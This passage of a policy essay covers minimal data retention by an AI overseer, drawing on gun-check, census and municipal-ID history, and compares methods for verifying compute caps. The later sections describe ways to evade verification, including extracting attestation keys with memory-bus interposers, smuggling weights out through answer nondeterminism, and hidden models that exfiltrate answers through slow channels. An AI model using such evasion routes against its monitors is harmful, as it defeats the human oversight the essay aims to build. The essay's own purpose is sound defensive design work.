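| Aggregating | The overseer keeps only the industry's total compute | Group figures |
| Keeping data with the company | A cloud provider stores customer records and answers specific questions | The power to ask, one company at a time |
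| Short retention | The overseer deletes test transcripts after 90 days | The last 90 days |
| Verified deletion | Several parties watch the destruction of the only key to an encrypted file | Whatever someone copied beforehand |

Aggregating data offers less protection than it seems to. The American census tables of 1942 contained no names, yet the army could use them against a whole ethnic group. Totals also reveal a lot about each company in an industry with few members. If an overseer publishes the combined compute of two developers, each can subtract its own figure and learn the other's.

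### Records that outlived their purpose

Dutch municipalities had recorded residents' religion in their population registers since the nineteenth century for ordinary administration. Germany took control of the registers when it occupied the country in May 1940. In January 1941 the occupiers ordered everyone with a Jewish grandparent to report to the local register, and about 160,000 people did. Jacob Lentz, the Dutch official in charge of inspecting the registers, designed an identity card that was very hard to forge and built a central index to go with it.

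About 140,000 Jews lived in the Netherlands, and the Germans murdered roughly 102,000 of them, close to three-quarters. The share was about 40% in Belgium and about 25% in France.

Historians cannot isolate how much of the difference the registers caused. The Germans registered Jews in Belgium and occupied France too. The Netherlands also had an occupation government in which the SS was unusually strong, officials who mostly cooperated, and few routes of escape. Marnix Croes and Peter Tammes (2004) found that survival varied widely between Dutch municipalities, although all of them kept the same kind of register. And since the occupiers ordered a fresh registration, they could have made a list even if the old registers had not recorded religion. The old registers probably did their harm in narrower ways. Officials could use them to find people who had failed to report, and the registers made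 it harder to live under a false name.

In March 1943 resistance members disguised as policemen set fire to Amsterdam's register, but they burned only about 15% of the cards, and the Germans executed twelve of those involved. In April 1944 British aircraft bombed the building in The Hague that housed the central index, killing about 60 people. By then almost all the deportations had taken place.

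In Afghanistan, the United States and its allies built biometric databases to identify bomb makers and to stop commanders from drawing pay for nonexistent soldiers. Eileen Guo and Hikmat Noori reported in *MIT Technology Review* in August 2021 that the payroll system for the army and police held about half a million records. Each record had at least 40 fields, including the names of relatives and of the elders who had vouched for the recruit. The system had no rule for deleting data. That month the Taliban took Kabul and the ministries that had used the payroll system.

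Human Rights Watch reported in 2022 that the Taliban had scanned the fingerprints and irises of some people they detained. Outsiders don't know how many people the databases helped the Taliban find, since they also had informants and paper files. Copies of the data had also spread abroad. In 2022 the German security researcher Matthias Marx and colleagues bought an American military scanner on eBay for $68. Its memory card held the names, photographs, fingerprints and iris scans of 2,632 people.

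An auditor needs to be able to compare fingerprints to catch a commander who claims the same soldier twice. The names of village elders help very little with this, but they would be useful to anyone hunting the soldier's family.

### American gun sales

American gun law shows how a government can check millions of people without keeping a list of those who pass. A buyer fills in a form at a licensed dealer, who contacts the FBI's background check system. The FBI answers "proceed", "denied" or "delayed", and if it has not decided after three business days, the dealer may complete the sale. The dealer keeps the form, and the FBI keeps its records of denials. But within 24 hours of approving a buyer, the FBI must destroy everything that identifies them, keeping only a transaction number and a date.

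A separate law forbids a national registry. In a letter to Congress's auditors, Senator Charles Grassley quotes the 1986 provision, under which no federal rule may establish "any system of registration of firearms, firearms owners, or firearms transactions". States such as California can still keep their own records.

The 24-hour limit took years to adopt. The Brady Act, which created the checks, required the FBI to destroy records of approved sales but set no deadline. In 1998 the Justice Department proposed to keep them for 18 months, then settled on six months. *Gun Control* (2002), a report by the Government Accountability Office, recounts that the National Rifle Association sued for immediate destruction and lost because the act set no deadline. The department cut the limit to 90 days in July 2001. Congress then set the current limit, which took effect in July 2004.

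#### A search after September 11

Officials found another use for the records while they still existed. The rules allowed the FBI to consult its log of approved buyers only to run and audit the system. After the attacks of September 2001, the FBI wanted to look up suspects in the log. The Justice Department's lawyers allowed the search on 1 October. They accepted that its "more immediate purpose" was the terrorism investigation, but reasoned that looking for people who may not legally own a gun also tests whether the system gives correct answers. The department suspended such searches on 17 October, then let them resume in late December for people known to be barred from buying guns.

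Many people would have approved of this search, but the purpose limitation failed as soon as someone could describe the new use as an audit. A one-day limit on keeping data leaves almost nothing to search, however officials describe the search.

That limit has now lasted more than 22 years, under presidents of both parties and through many mass shootings that prompted calls for stricter control. Deletion is only part of the reason. Organised gun owners also vote, give money and sue, so a politician who proposed a longer limit would suffer politically. AI developers could defend a limit on their own declarations in much the same way. Cloud companies' customers have no comparable lobby, so the rules about their data would need more protection in the law itself.

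#### What a short limit costs

Before the change, GAO examined what the FBI would lose. In the first six months of the 90-day limit, the FBI made 235 attempts to retrieve guns from buyers it should have refused. GAO's figures show how many of these attempts would have been possible under a shorter limit.

| Records kept for | Retrievals the FBI could have started |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 7 (3%) |
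| 10 days | 53 (23%) |
| 30 days | 116 (49%) |
| 60 days | 192 (82%) |
| 80 days | 235 (100%) |

The FBI took an average of 34 days to discover the mistake. The true average was probably longer, because the FBI erased its working copy on day 80 and could not count mistakes that came to light later. Any agency that deletes data will have the same problem working out how long it should have kept them.

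In one case, a man bought a gun in September 2001 and tried to buy another in October. The second background check found a protection order from January that had not been in the database during the first check. Because the FBI still had a record of the September sale, it could try to recover the first gun.

The Justice Department suggested keeping only the dealer's identification number for 90 days, so that investigators could get the buyer's name at the shop. GAO thought this would still allow about half of the 228 retrievals that next-day deletion would prevent. In the other half, examiners had found the earlier mistake when the same person came back, and they needed the name to connect the two sales.

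Some of the losses were easier to avoid. The FBI could audit its examiners every day instead of every month, which would take ten more staff. Inspectors could ask the FBI to repeat a check instead of consulting the old one. Buyers the system kept confusing with criminals could choose to leave their details on file. Most retrievals concerned sales that went ahead because the FBI had missed its three-day deadline, and the proposed rule let it keep those unresolved records for up to 90 days.

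#### The dealers' own records

When police recover a gun at a crime scene, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) has no list of owners to consult. It asks the manufacturer, which names a distributor, which names a shop. The shop then looks through its forms for the buyer. Since 1978 Congress has barred ATF from spending money to centralise dealers' records. ATF has said a routine trace takes a week or more, though it can finish an urgent one in about a day.

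Closed businesses slow the work further. They must send their records to ATF, and more than a third of traces involve at least one closed business. According to GAO's *Firearms Data* (2016), ATF held almost 300 million scanned images of such records in May 2016. To comply with the ban, it stores them in a format that can't be searched by text, so staff sometimes go through thousands of pages to find one sale. In fiscal year 2015, ATF identified a retail dealer or buyer in about 68% of completed traces. The others failed for several reasons, including poor descriptions of the gun.

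A quicker arrangement covers 35 manufacturers, importers and wholesalers. Each keeps its sales records on its own on-site server, and ATF can search those records only by exact serial number. An investigator can therefore trace a gun to its buyer but cannot search for a person to list that person's guns.

GAO examined four ATF systems and found that two had broken the ban on centralising records. Eight companies in the serial-number scheme closed between 2000 and 2012. They returned their servers to ATF empty, but also sent backup disks that still held the data, which ATF loaded onto a single server of its own. Most of these records concerned sales to other businesses. ATF searched them only by serial number, but officials told GAO that they could have reconfigured the server to search any field, including those with buyers' details.

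The other breach began in 2007, when ATF inspectors near the Mexican border started recording used guns at pawnbrokers without linking them to any criminal investigation. ATF's lawyers had the programme stopped in 2009, but the data stayed in the system. ATF deleted both sets of data in March 2016, during GAO's audit.

GAO also found more than 10,000 buyers' names that ATF should have erased under its own two-year limit. Even when staff erased a name, the scan of the original form stayed in an image archive indefinitely.

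None of this was a national registry of gun owners, but the unlawful server existed for about 16 years before GAO challenged it. A limit on what data an agency may keep therefore needs an auditor who can inspect the agency's systems. GAO answers to Congress rather than to the president, who directs ATF.

### New York's identity card

In 2014 New York City created an identity card for any resident, including immigrants without legal status. Many applicants proved their identity with a foreign passport, which an immigration officer might take as a sign that the holder was in the country unlawfully. The first version of the law barred the city from keeping copies of applicants' documents. City Limits, a local news site, reports that the police wanted copies to investigate fraud, and that City Hall told immigrant groups that keeping them was the only way to get the card. Route Fifty's *Cities,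 states seek to protect immigrants’ data from federal officials* (2017) reports that few other American cities with such cards kept documents.

The final law let the city keep scans for two years. By 31 December 2016, three weeks before the next president took office, the city's welfare agency had to decide whether it still needed them. If it did not, or if it made no decision, the city had to destroy them. Brooklyn Eagle's *NYC municipal ID has provision to delete personal data* (2015) reported almost two years before the election that the provision was meant to protect applicants if a conservative Republican became president and demanded the data.

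Because destruction was the default, an official could not preserve the scans by doing nothing, but outsiders could still go to court to preserve them. After Donald Trump won the presidential election, two Republican members of the state assembly, Ronald Castorina and Nicole Malliotakis, requested the scans under the state's freedom-of-information law and sued to prevent their destruction. On 5 December 2016 a judge temporarily ordered the city to keep everything.

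The legislators said that terrorists might use the card to open bank accounts, and a police union leader testified that investigators are always better off with more information. But John Miller, the police department's intelligence chief, said that keeping the scans was the greater security risk because hackers could get into any network. Judge Philip Minardo dismissed the suit, *In the matter of Ronald Castorina, Jr. and Nicole Malliotakis*, in April 2017, largely because the legislators had suffered no injury that entitled them to challenge the law.

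DNAinfo (2017) reported that the city still had to store the scans because the legislators had asked for more time to appeal and had filed a second suit. Judge Nancy Bannon (2019), in *Matter of Castorina v New York City Human Resources Admin*, rejected that suit on 31 July 2019, 31 months after the deadline for destruction. The dispute still covered 886,491 documents, including 376,692 foreign passports.

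The card's founders had planned for a hostile president, but not for a records request from two state legislators. A city can decide how long it keeps its papers, but as Minardo noted, state law restricts the destruction of documents that someone has already requested. There is no public report that immigration officials obtained the scans in those years, but the applicants had to depend on a series of court rulings, when the law had led them to expect that the scans would be gone.

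New applicants were better off, because in December 2016 the city decided to stop copying their documents. Newsday reported that it still kept their names, addresses, signatures and photographs. The programme had 1,887,649 cardholders by the end of 2025, according to the New York City Human Resources Administration's *New York City Identity Card Program Quarterly Report* (2026). Software compared each new photograph with the earlier ones to catch fraud. The agency gave no applicant's details to law enforcement in the quarter the report covers. Citizens hold the card too, so the list does not show who lacks legal status, but it would still give a hostile controller the faces and addresses of almost 1.9 million people.

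Chicago's municipal ID card shows the difference between collecting data and not collecting it. City staff returned the papers of people who applied in person and kept no online record of them. In December 2024 the city also began accepting online applications, and state law requires agencies to retain records submitted that way. Immigration and Customs Enforcement later subpoenaed records identifying applicants. WTTW News' *Chicago to Stop Accepting Online Applications for Municipal IDs After ICE Subpoena* reports that the city refused to comply and closed the online system. The city faced a legal fight over the online applicants' records, but it had no online records of in-person applicants to hand over.

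### How deletion fails

A single court order can stop a company from deleting the data of millions of people. OpenAI normally erased a chat within 30 days after its user deleted it. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge hearing the *New York Times*' copyright suit against the company, ordered it to preserve chats that it would otherwise have erased. The newspaper wanted evidence that ChatGPT had reproduced its articles. Nobody could know in advance which chats contained that evidence, so the order covered users who had nothing to do with the dispute.

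OpenAI's duty to save new chats ended that September, but it had to keep most of what it had already saved. The order did not affect business customers with "zero data retention" agreements, because OpenAI had never stored their chats.

Legal holds of this kind are useful because a company facing a lawsuit should not be able to destroy evidence. Occasionally a court goes further and requires new records. In 2007 an American judge ordered TorrentSpy, a file-sharing search site, to start logging its users' internet addresses, which had previously passed through its computers' memory without being saved. A court can therefore override even a policy of not collecting data, though TorrentSpy's past users stayed anonymous.

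Deletion can fail less noticeably when data survives in backups and other copies. The FBI had to erase its gun records on day 80 to meet a 90-day limit, because backups lasted another ten days. Whatever the legal limit, the working copy must be deleted early enough for the backups to expire in time. ATF's contractor deleted the closed companies' sales data from their servers, but only after moving it to the backup disks.

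Encryption offers a way to erase every copy at once.

1. The overseer encrypts each file with its own key before storing it, so that the backups are encrypted too.
2. A tamper-resistant device holds the only copy of the key and decrypts the file when authorised staff need it.
3. On the deletion date the device destroys the key while an auditor watches.
4. Every remaining copy of the file becomes unreadable.

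This fails if anyone copied the key, photographed the screen or saved the decrypted text. To show that a particular small device is empty, Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik (2010) proposed filling its whole memory with random data and having it compute an answer that depends on all of that data. A device that still held an old file would not have room for all the random data, and could not compute the correct answer. But the test covers only that device, and nobody can prove that no copy exists elsewhere. Verified deletion therefore means that honest witnesses saw every known copy become useless.

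### A retention schedule for AI oversight data

An AI overseer could apply the gun-check model to each kind of record by keeping the exceptions, deleting the routine approvals, and leaving details with the company. The retention periods below are judgements, and the overseer should revise them once it knows how long problems take to surface.

| Record | Overseer keeps | Company keeps | What the overseer loses |
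|---|---|---|---|
| Compute declarations | Developer, model and rounded compute, for two years | Detailed training logs, until two years after it retires the model | Exact figures it can check without asking |
| Customer checks | Refusals for two years, approvals for one week | Identity records, until two years after the account closes | A searchable history when a new suspect appears |
| Evaluation transcripts | Scores and methods permanently, failed tests until the model retires, the rest for 90 days | The tested version of the model and all transcripts | Independent evidence about tests the model passed |
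| Incident reports | A description without names permanently, identities until the case closes | The full technical record, for five years | A way back to the witness |

Compute declarations that said only "above" or "below" the threshold would reveal the least, but they would make evasion easy. If the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, a developer could report a run of 6 × 10^24 in January and continue training the same model with another 6 × 10^24 in September. Each run is below the threshold, but the total is 1.2 × 10^25. An overseer that had deleted the January figure after 90 days could not calculate that total. Rounded figures kept for two years would show that the total exceeded the threshold, without revealing much to a rival about how the developer trains its models.

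The detailed logs can stay with the developer if the overseer records a fingerprint of them when they are made, as with the request log described earlier. The developer could still lose or withhold the logs, but it could not alter them without the overseer being able to detect it. The AI Act already requires makers of high-risk systems to keep their technical documentation available for inspection for ten years.

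A cloud provider could ask the overseer about a new customer and receive only "proceed", "denied" or "delayed". Like the FBI, the overseer would lose the ability to notice later that an approved customer was a front for someone else, so it would have to ask the providers. That should be faster than tracing a gun, because a few companies rent out most of the world's large clusters, while the United States has tens of thousands of gun dealers.

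Providers need to keep records of customers' identities for much longer than 90 days. Training a model can take months, and the harm may come after the customer has closed the account. IBM's 2025 survey of hacked organisations found that they took about six months on average to notice a breach. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers keep foreign customers' identity records for at least two years after an account closes.

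The overseer should be able to search by chip or dangerous model to find who rented the computing power, but not by person to find everything that person has rented. ATF's search by serial number works this way. The provider's system should enforce the restriction, since ATF could have removed the restriction from a server it ran itself.

*Evaluation transcripts.* Tests for dangerous abilities can produce working attack code or steps towards a pathogen, so a large archive of transcripts would attract thieves and spy agencies. Inspectors can often rerun a test instead of rereading its transcript, if the developer has kept the version of the model they examined. Rerunning is not always enough, because models give varied answers and researchers may later want the original transcript to see whether a model behaved well only because it had recognised the test. Keeping transcripts for ninety days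 gives the developer time to dispute a result and an outside reviewer time to read a sample. The overseer should keep transcripts of failed tests for longer, encrypted under keys that several parties hold, because a decision to restrict a model may end up in court.

Incident reports become more useful with age, since a pattern may show only after dozens of similar faults. The names in them stop being useful much sooner. NASA has collected confidential safety reports from American pilots since 1976. Its staff may call a pilot with questions, then they cut the strip with the pilot's name from the report and mail it back. The description stays in a public database. An AI overseer could do the same for an engineer who reports a fault, except when the report contains evidence of a crime. It should also delete the technical details of a vulnerability once developers have repaired it, unless a court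 case depends on them.

The law that creates the overseer would have to contain this schedule. American federal agencies cannot destroy records without approval from the National Archives, and New York's experience shows that a freedom-of-information request can interfere with a local deletion rule. The law could also let a judge freeze records for an investigation, but only those about a named company or model, and only for six months at a time. If a judge could freeze all records, as in the order OpenAI faced, any lawsuit could lead to the archive that the schedule was meant to prevent.

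The overseer should delete developers' files on schedule but keep records of its own actions, including log entries showing who opened each file, when and for what stated purpose. Deleting those records after 90 days as well would destroy evidence against an official who had passed a developer's file to a spy agency.

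## How a check can reveal only compliance

For some rules, an overseer doesn't need a developer's figures. If it never receives them, it can't leak them or hand them to a new controller, and it has nothing to delete. If the law caps the compute for a training run at 10^26 operations (FLOP), for example, the overseer needs to know only whether the run stayed under the cap. It doesn't need the exact total, and the logs behind that total could reveal the developer's training methods to a rival.

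An information barrier is a device that measures something secret and shows the inspector only a pass or fail result. It could check compliance with the compute cap in four steps.

1. Each AI chip logs the work it does and signs the log.
2. The developer computes a hash, or fingerprint, of the logs and gives it to the overseer, but keeps the logs.
3. A program that both sides have read confirms that the logs match the fingerprint, adds them up and compares the total with the cap.
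4. The overseer sees one bit of information, a yes or a no.

Most of the difficulty is in the first step, showing that the numbers describe what the chips really did. Adding up a million numbers in secret is fairly easy.

### Counting the work

AI chips already contain counters that could feed such a log. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, describe how Nvidia estimates a chip's utilisation from two of them, one for how often its matrix-multiplication units are busy and one for its clock speed. The total then follows from a simple product:

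operations = utilisation × peak speed × number of chips × seconds

Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days on 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, and the counters show 40% utilisation. The total is about 3.1 × 10^25 operations, well under the cap.

In controlled tests, the estimate came within two percentage points of the true utilisation. At 40% utilisation, a two-point error changes the total by 5%, so the rule needs a margin for runs that end close to the cap. Developers' own software can be much less accurate. For one job on 288 chips, it reported 54% utilisation when the counters showed 26%, because it had miscounted the model's operations. However, Nvidia designed the measure to find wasted chip time, and the tests did not involve an owner who tampers with the counters.

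The law also has to define what counts as an operation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a developer might declare a run of 10^25 operations when the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. Either figure would work as long as the law specifies which one to report.

Another problem is that chips constantly exchange results, so a total across many chips can count the same operations twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends the result back. If each chip keeps a single running total, A adds B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and gets 5,000, although the two have done only 3,000. Petrie and Aarne propose that the guarantee processor beside each chip keep a separate count for every chip that could have influenced its data. Chips would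 attach this list of counts to whatever they send, and the receiver would keep the higher figure for each chip listed. For a million chips, the list would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data they already exchange.

A developer could still save a half-trained model and bring it back later as "outside data", with its count reset to zero. The design therefore hashes everything that enters the cluster and makes the data wait unless an auditor vouches for it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that with a cap of 10^26 and a three-month wait, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 by restarting.

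### Committing to the logs

The fingerprint of the logs is a commitment, which fixes their contents without revealing them. Without it, a developer could wait to learn which part the overseer wanted to examine and repair only that part. As in the request log described earlier, the developer adds a long random number to the logs before hashing them.

If the developer arranges its records in a hash tree, it can later reveal one record and prove that it was there from the start. *OVIG* (2026) applies this to training. The developer commits to a series of saved states of the model before auditors pick intervals at random. The developer then reveals the states at both ends of each interval, and the auditors rerun the training in between to check whether the first state leads to the second.

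A developer can commit to a false log as easily as to a true one, so some other evidence must show that the log matches what the chips ran.

### Three ways to run the comparison

| | Zero-knowledge proof | Trusted execution environment | Computer in a secured room |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | The committed logs, on the developer's own machine | Encrypted logs and an approved program | Logs, data and model states for the sampled work |
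| What comes out | A short proof that the total is under the cap | The answer, signed together with the identity of the program | The answer, once the developer's guards have checked it |
| What the two sides must trust | The cryptography and the wording of the statement | The chip maker, the program and whoever can touch the machine | Their own guards and their own inspection of the equipment |
| Present cost | About 1,000 times the original work, if the proof covers the training | 1–3% for running a model, 10–13% for training on eight chips | Little computing, plus a building and staff |
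| Main weakness | Far too slow for a large training run | Physical attacks by the machine's owner | Still to be built and tested |

#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For example, a developer could use one to prove that a secret total is within a cap of 10. Suppose the total is 7, which leaves a gap of 3. The developer commits to the total and to the four binary digits of the gap, 0011. It then proves, without revealing these numbers, that each digit b satisfies b × (b − 1) = 0, which is true only of 0 and 1, and that the total plus the gap equals 10. A total of 12 would fail because it would need a gap of −2, which four binary digits cannot represent. The overseer learns only that the total is no higher than 10.

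This comparison takes little compute, but it assumes the committed logs are accurate. Without trusted counters, the developer would have to prove that the training was done as claimed. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) outlines how to do this for fine-tuning, in which a developer adjusts an existing model. The developer commits to the training data and the starting model, proves that each update used the right data and arithmetic, and combines these proofs into one short proof.

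A proof takes seconds at most to check but far longer to generate. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving one fine-tuning step takes two to four minutes on a data-centre chip for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, the 10,000 chips in the example would need almost 250 years to prove their 90 days of training.

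Part of the reason is that a proof has to account for every intermediate value in the calculation, which can take far more memory than the model. The arithmetic also differs, since AI chips get their speed from using numbers 8 or 16 bits long, whereas some proof systems need numbers of about 256 bits.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) saves time by leaving the training steps out of the proof. The auditor first specifies a test, but chooses the test texts only after the developer has committed to the finished model, so the developer cannot tune the model to them. Proofs took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. They show how the finished model performs, but not how much compute went into it.

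For the cap, zero-knowledge proofs can keep the total secret, but they cannot yet establish that it is correct. A proof also covers only the statement it was written for. If that statement leaves out a thousand of the developer's chips, the proof will still be valid, but the conclusion drawn from it will be wrong.

#### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor. The hardware encrypts its memory, so even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter what runs there. The hardware also issues an attestation, a signed statement identifying the software it has loaded. The developer sends in its encrypted logs, the approved program compares the total with the cap, and the overseer receives the signed answer. According to *Double Blind Evals* (2026), which applies the method to confidential safety audits, each participant can check the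 attestation without relying on a central service.

The signature depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. If they leak, or if the manufacturer mishandles the keys it uses to certify its chips, the signature proves nothing. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to one manufacturer's version, adds that an attestation shows which code the chip loaded, but not that the code is correct. That manufacturer's design also assumes that whoever physically hosts the machine will not attack the hardware. This is reasonable when a business rents a server from a cloud company, but in a compute check the host may be the developer under inspection.

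Researchers demonstrated the danger in 2025 with two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, which *TEE Anchor* (2026) summarises. The attacker fits a small device between a computer's memory modules and their slots. Because the processor always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way, the attacker can use the patterns to extract secrets. The TEE.fail team obtained the keys that sign attestations, and could then run AI work outside the sealed area and still pass Nvidia's checks. A developer that did the same could sign an attestation that any run was "under the cap". Fixing the flaw requires hardware changes. *TEE Anchor* notes that tightly guarded data centres resist such attacks better, but that helps the overseer only if the guards don't work for the developer.

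The comparison could run on one ordinary processor. Protecting the logs is harder, because the training would have to happen inside sealed areas too. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the slowdown from this protection on a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips. Well-configured systems were 1 to 3% slower when running models and 10 to 13% slower when training them. Poor settings raised the slowdown to between 30 and 40%. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business, and they measured speed without testing security. Their server relied on Intel's TDX, and the TEE.fail team had already extracted keys from TDX on earlier processors.

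These results partly supersede Ansari's April 2026 judgement that the method could not yet cover work spread over several chips. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) explains that the older H100 did not encrypt its own memory or the direct links between chips. The B200 encrypts those links. But the largest training runs use thousands of chips across many servers, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers.

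*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a compromise that avoids sealing every AI chip but checks only a sample of the fine-tuning. The developer fine-tunes a model on ordinary chips, commits to hashes of the intermediate states as it goes, and stores the states themselves. A sealed area on an ordinary processor later recomputes whichever parts the client selects.

#### A computer in a secured room

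Baker and colleagues describe a "trusted cluster" that lets each side rely mainly on its own people. The overseer supplies, guards and operates the computer, so it knows the program runs correctly. The developer controls the outer room, where its staff block cables and radio signals, search people on their way out and make sure only the agreed answer leaves. The computer can therefore take in large amounts of secret data and release only a single bit. It reruns random samples of the declared work and compares the results with the developer's records.

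Checking only a sample takes little compute. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) estimates the compute needed to check a service the size of OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to many AI models. Rerunning 50 batches a day would take about 0.001% of the service's daily compute, and rerunning 500 batches of very long texts would take about 0.16%. These estimates are for answering users' requests. Rerunning pieces of a training run would take more compute, since each piece involves much more work.

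The room has its own weak points. A guard might take a bribe. The overseer may also have to use the same type of chip as the developer, since one expert told Baker and colleagues that imitating an AI chip on other hardware would multiply the cost by around 10,000. That chip could contain a back door. A developer might also fake training records that pass a partial rerun, so the computer would have to run further tests to catch them.

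The best method depends on who is checking whom. A national regulator could probably accept a trusted execution environment for a developer that rents its chips from a cloud company, as long as the two are independent. Two rival governments would have good reason to prefer the room, since neither would want to depend on the other's chip makers.

### The six-layer framework

Even a perfect comparison can settle only part of the question. Baker and colleagues' 2025 framework divides verifying an AI agreement into four subgoals.

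| Subgoal | What the inspector has to establish | For the compute cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | The developer did the work it declared | The run really used 3.1 × 10^25 operations |
| 1B | The declared work obeys the rule | 3.1 × 10^25 is below 10^26 |
| 2A | Known data centres did no other large-scale work | The same chips did not secretly train a second model |
| 2B | There are no undeclared large clusters | The developer has no hidden site |

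The one-bit comparison settles 1B. A cheat will look for the subgoal that is easiest to evade, so the arrangement is only about as strong as its weakest part.

The framework's six layers are the six ways of checking described earlier for an AI inspectorate. In a full version, each layer is meant to meet all four subgoals on its own.

| Layer | What it would show | What Baker and colleagues say about readiness |
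|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed certificates of what each chip ran; locked chips would refuse to work at undeclared sites | Existing features are probably breakable, and a fix may require new chips |
| Network taps | Whether data passing between chips fits the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned networking hardware |
| Analog sensors | Whether power use and similar signals leave room for undeclared work | Inspectors could add sensors to existing chips, but methods of analysis are incomplete |
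| Whistleblower programmes | False declarations or hidden sites that staff know about | Ready to introduce, with uncertain results |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between people's accounts | Simple and familiar, but depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Independent evidence, even without the developer's cooperation | Already in use, but hard for other countries to verify |

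The people-based layers could start with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They doubt the chips partly because of past vulnerabilities. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 in its own and AMD's technologies for sealed computing and related functions. If a flaw is in the hardware, owners may have to replace millions of chips.

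Sensors outside the chips avoid some of these problems but are less precise. An inspector who estimates operations from electricity use has to accept a margin of error, and could miss a small amount of undeclared work that falls within it.

Secrets are hard to keep in a large workforce. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 to its Gemini models. Automation could reduce these numbers, leaving fewer people able to report a violation. The layers of verification are also less independent than they look if one government controls both the building and the staff, because it could tamper with the sensors and intimidate the engineers at the same time (a common-cause failure).

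### Fingerprinting a cluster's traffic

A developer that trains a model in secret usually has to get something out of the data centre to benefit from it. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) therefore propose putting a device on every data link between an AI cluster and the outside world to record a fingerprint of everything that passes through. The proposal addresses subgoals 1A and 2A.

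1. The developer and the overseer produce random numbers together. Each commits to a number, both reveal their numbers, and the device combines the two, so neither side controls the result.
2. The device uses these numbers to overwrite the parts of each data packet that a sender can normally choose freely. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule. Otherwise the developer could hide messages in the packets' labels or timing.
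3. It hashes the packets' contents and sends the overseer only the hashes. The developer stores the contents.
4. The overseer later picks hashes at random. The developer must send the matching data to a secured room, where a computer reruns the work and checks that it produces the same hash.

The developer and the overseer do not need a processor that they both trust. Passive splitters copy the light in an optical fibre, so the developer can monitor the line to the overseer and confirm that it carries only the right hashes. The overseer can monitor the overwriting the same way.

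The overseer can detect false records by checking a random sample. If a fraction p of the records is false, k samples will include at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With 3,200 samples, the overseer has a 96% chance of catching a developer that falsifies one record in a thousand, whatever the size of the cluster. Storing the records would also be affordable. For 100,000 chips answering users' requests, the developer would have to keep at most 1,260 petabytes a year, on disks costing about €22.5 million, which Cankaya and colleagues estimate is less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

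A hash can reveal the text it covers if that text is too short. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of around 200,000. If each hash covered one token in a standard format, the overseer could hash every possible token and see which one matched. A single Bitcoin-mining chip could try about 5 × 10^20 possibilities in a month, enough to recover meaningful text of up to about seven tokens. The proposal would therefore put at least ten tokens into each message, or hash many packets together.

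The device exists only as a design, though engineers already use most of its components elsewhere. Its largest gap is in the model's answers. Because of small rounding differences, a rerun may not reproduce an answer exactly, so the overseer has to tolerate some variation. A developer could hide about 0.1 bits of information per token in that variation. With a cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, the developer could smuggle out 40 million bits a second, enough to export a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Exactly repeatable calculations would close most of this gap, and DeepSeek has published software for them. A developer could also send information by pretending that hardware had failed, but only at roughly 1,000 bits a day.

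The device also does not stop secret work inside the cluster. A hidden model could spend weeks on a research problem and send out a short answer that fits through one of the slower channels. A concealed radio would bypass the device, so inspectors would still have to watch the building. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft on a complete system for rival states, Cankaya asks experts to point out errors, which suggests that this work is still at an early stage.

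### How ten answers reveal a secret total

One yes-or-no answer reveals little, but an overseer that can keep asking with new thresholds can work out the total. Suppose it knows only that the total lies between 10^24 and 10^28 operations. For the run of 3.1 × 10^25 operations in the earlier example, its first four questions might go as follows.

| Is the total below... | Answer | What the overseer now knows |
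|---|---|---|
| 10^26? | Yes | Between 10^24 and 10^26 |
| 10^25? | No | Between 10^25 and 10^26 |
| 3.16 × 10^25? | Yes | Between 10^25 and 3.16 × 10^25 |
| 1.78 × 10^25? | No | Between 1.78 × 10^25 and 3.16 × 10^25 |

Each question halves the range of possible exponents, which starts 4 wide (from 24 to 28). After ten questions, the range is 4 ÷ 2^10, or about 0.0039. Since 10^0.0039 is about 1.009, the highest possible total is only about 0.9% above the lowest. The overseer now knows the total to within about 1%, although every check worked as designed and revealed only one bit.

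Fixed thresholds keep an overseer from working out a training run's exact compute through repeated checks. If the law allows only two thresholds, at 10^25 and 10^26 operations, the overseer can sort finished runs into three groups and learn nothing more by asking again. The timing of checks has to be fixed too, because an overseer that asked every day during training would learn when the run passed 10^25 operations and could use that to estimate the developer's computing speed. The program that runs the check also has to be fixed. If officials could write a new one for each check, they could ask whether the fifth digit of a secret number is even, then ask similar questions until they had the whole number.

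The law should therefore set the queries, thresholds, program and timing of checks in advance. A new threshold should apply only to runs that start after its publication. Otherwise, a rule-setter could work out the totals of earlier runs by changing the threshold repeatedly. Agencies that share answers should count as one questioner, because ten agencies with one threshold each could together learn as much as one agency with ten thresholds.

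### Rules that suit a one-bit check

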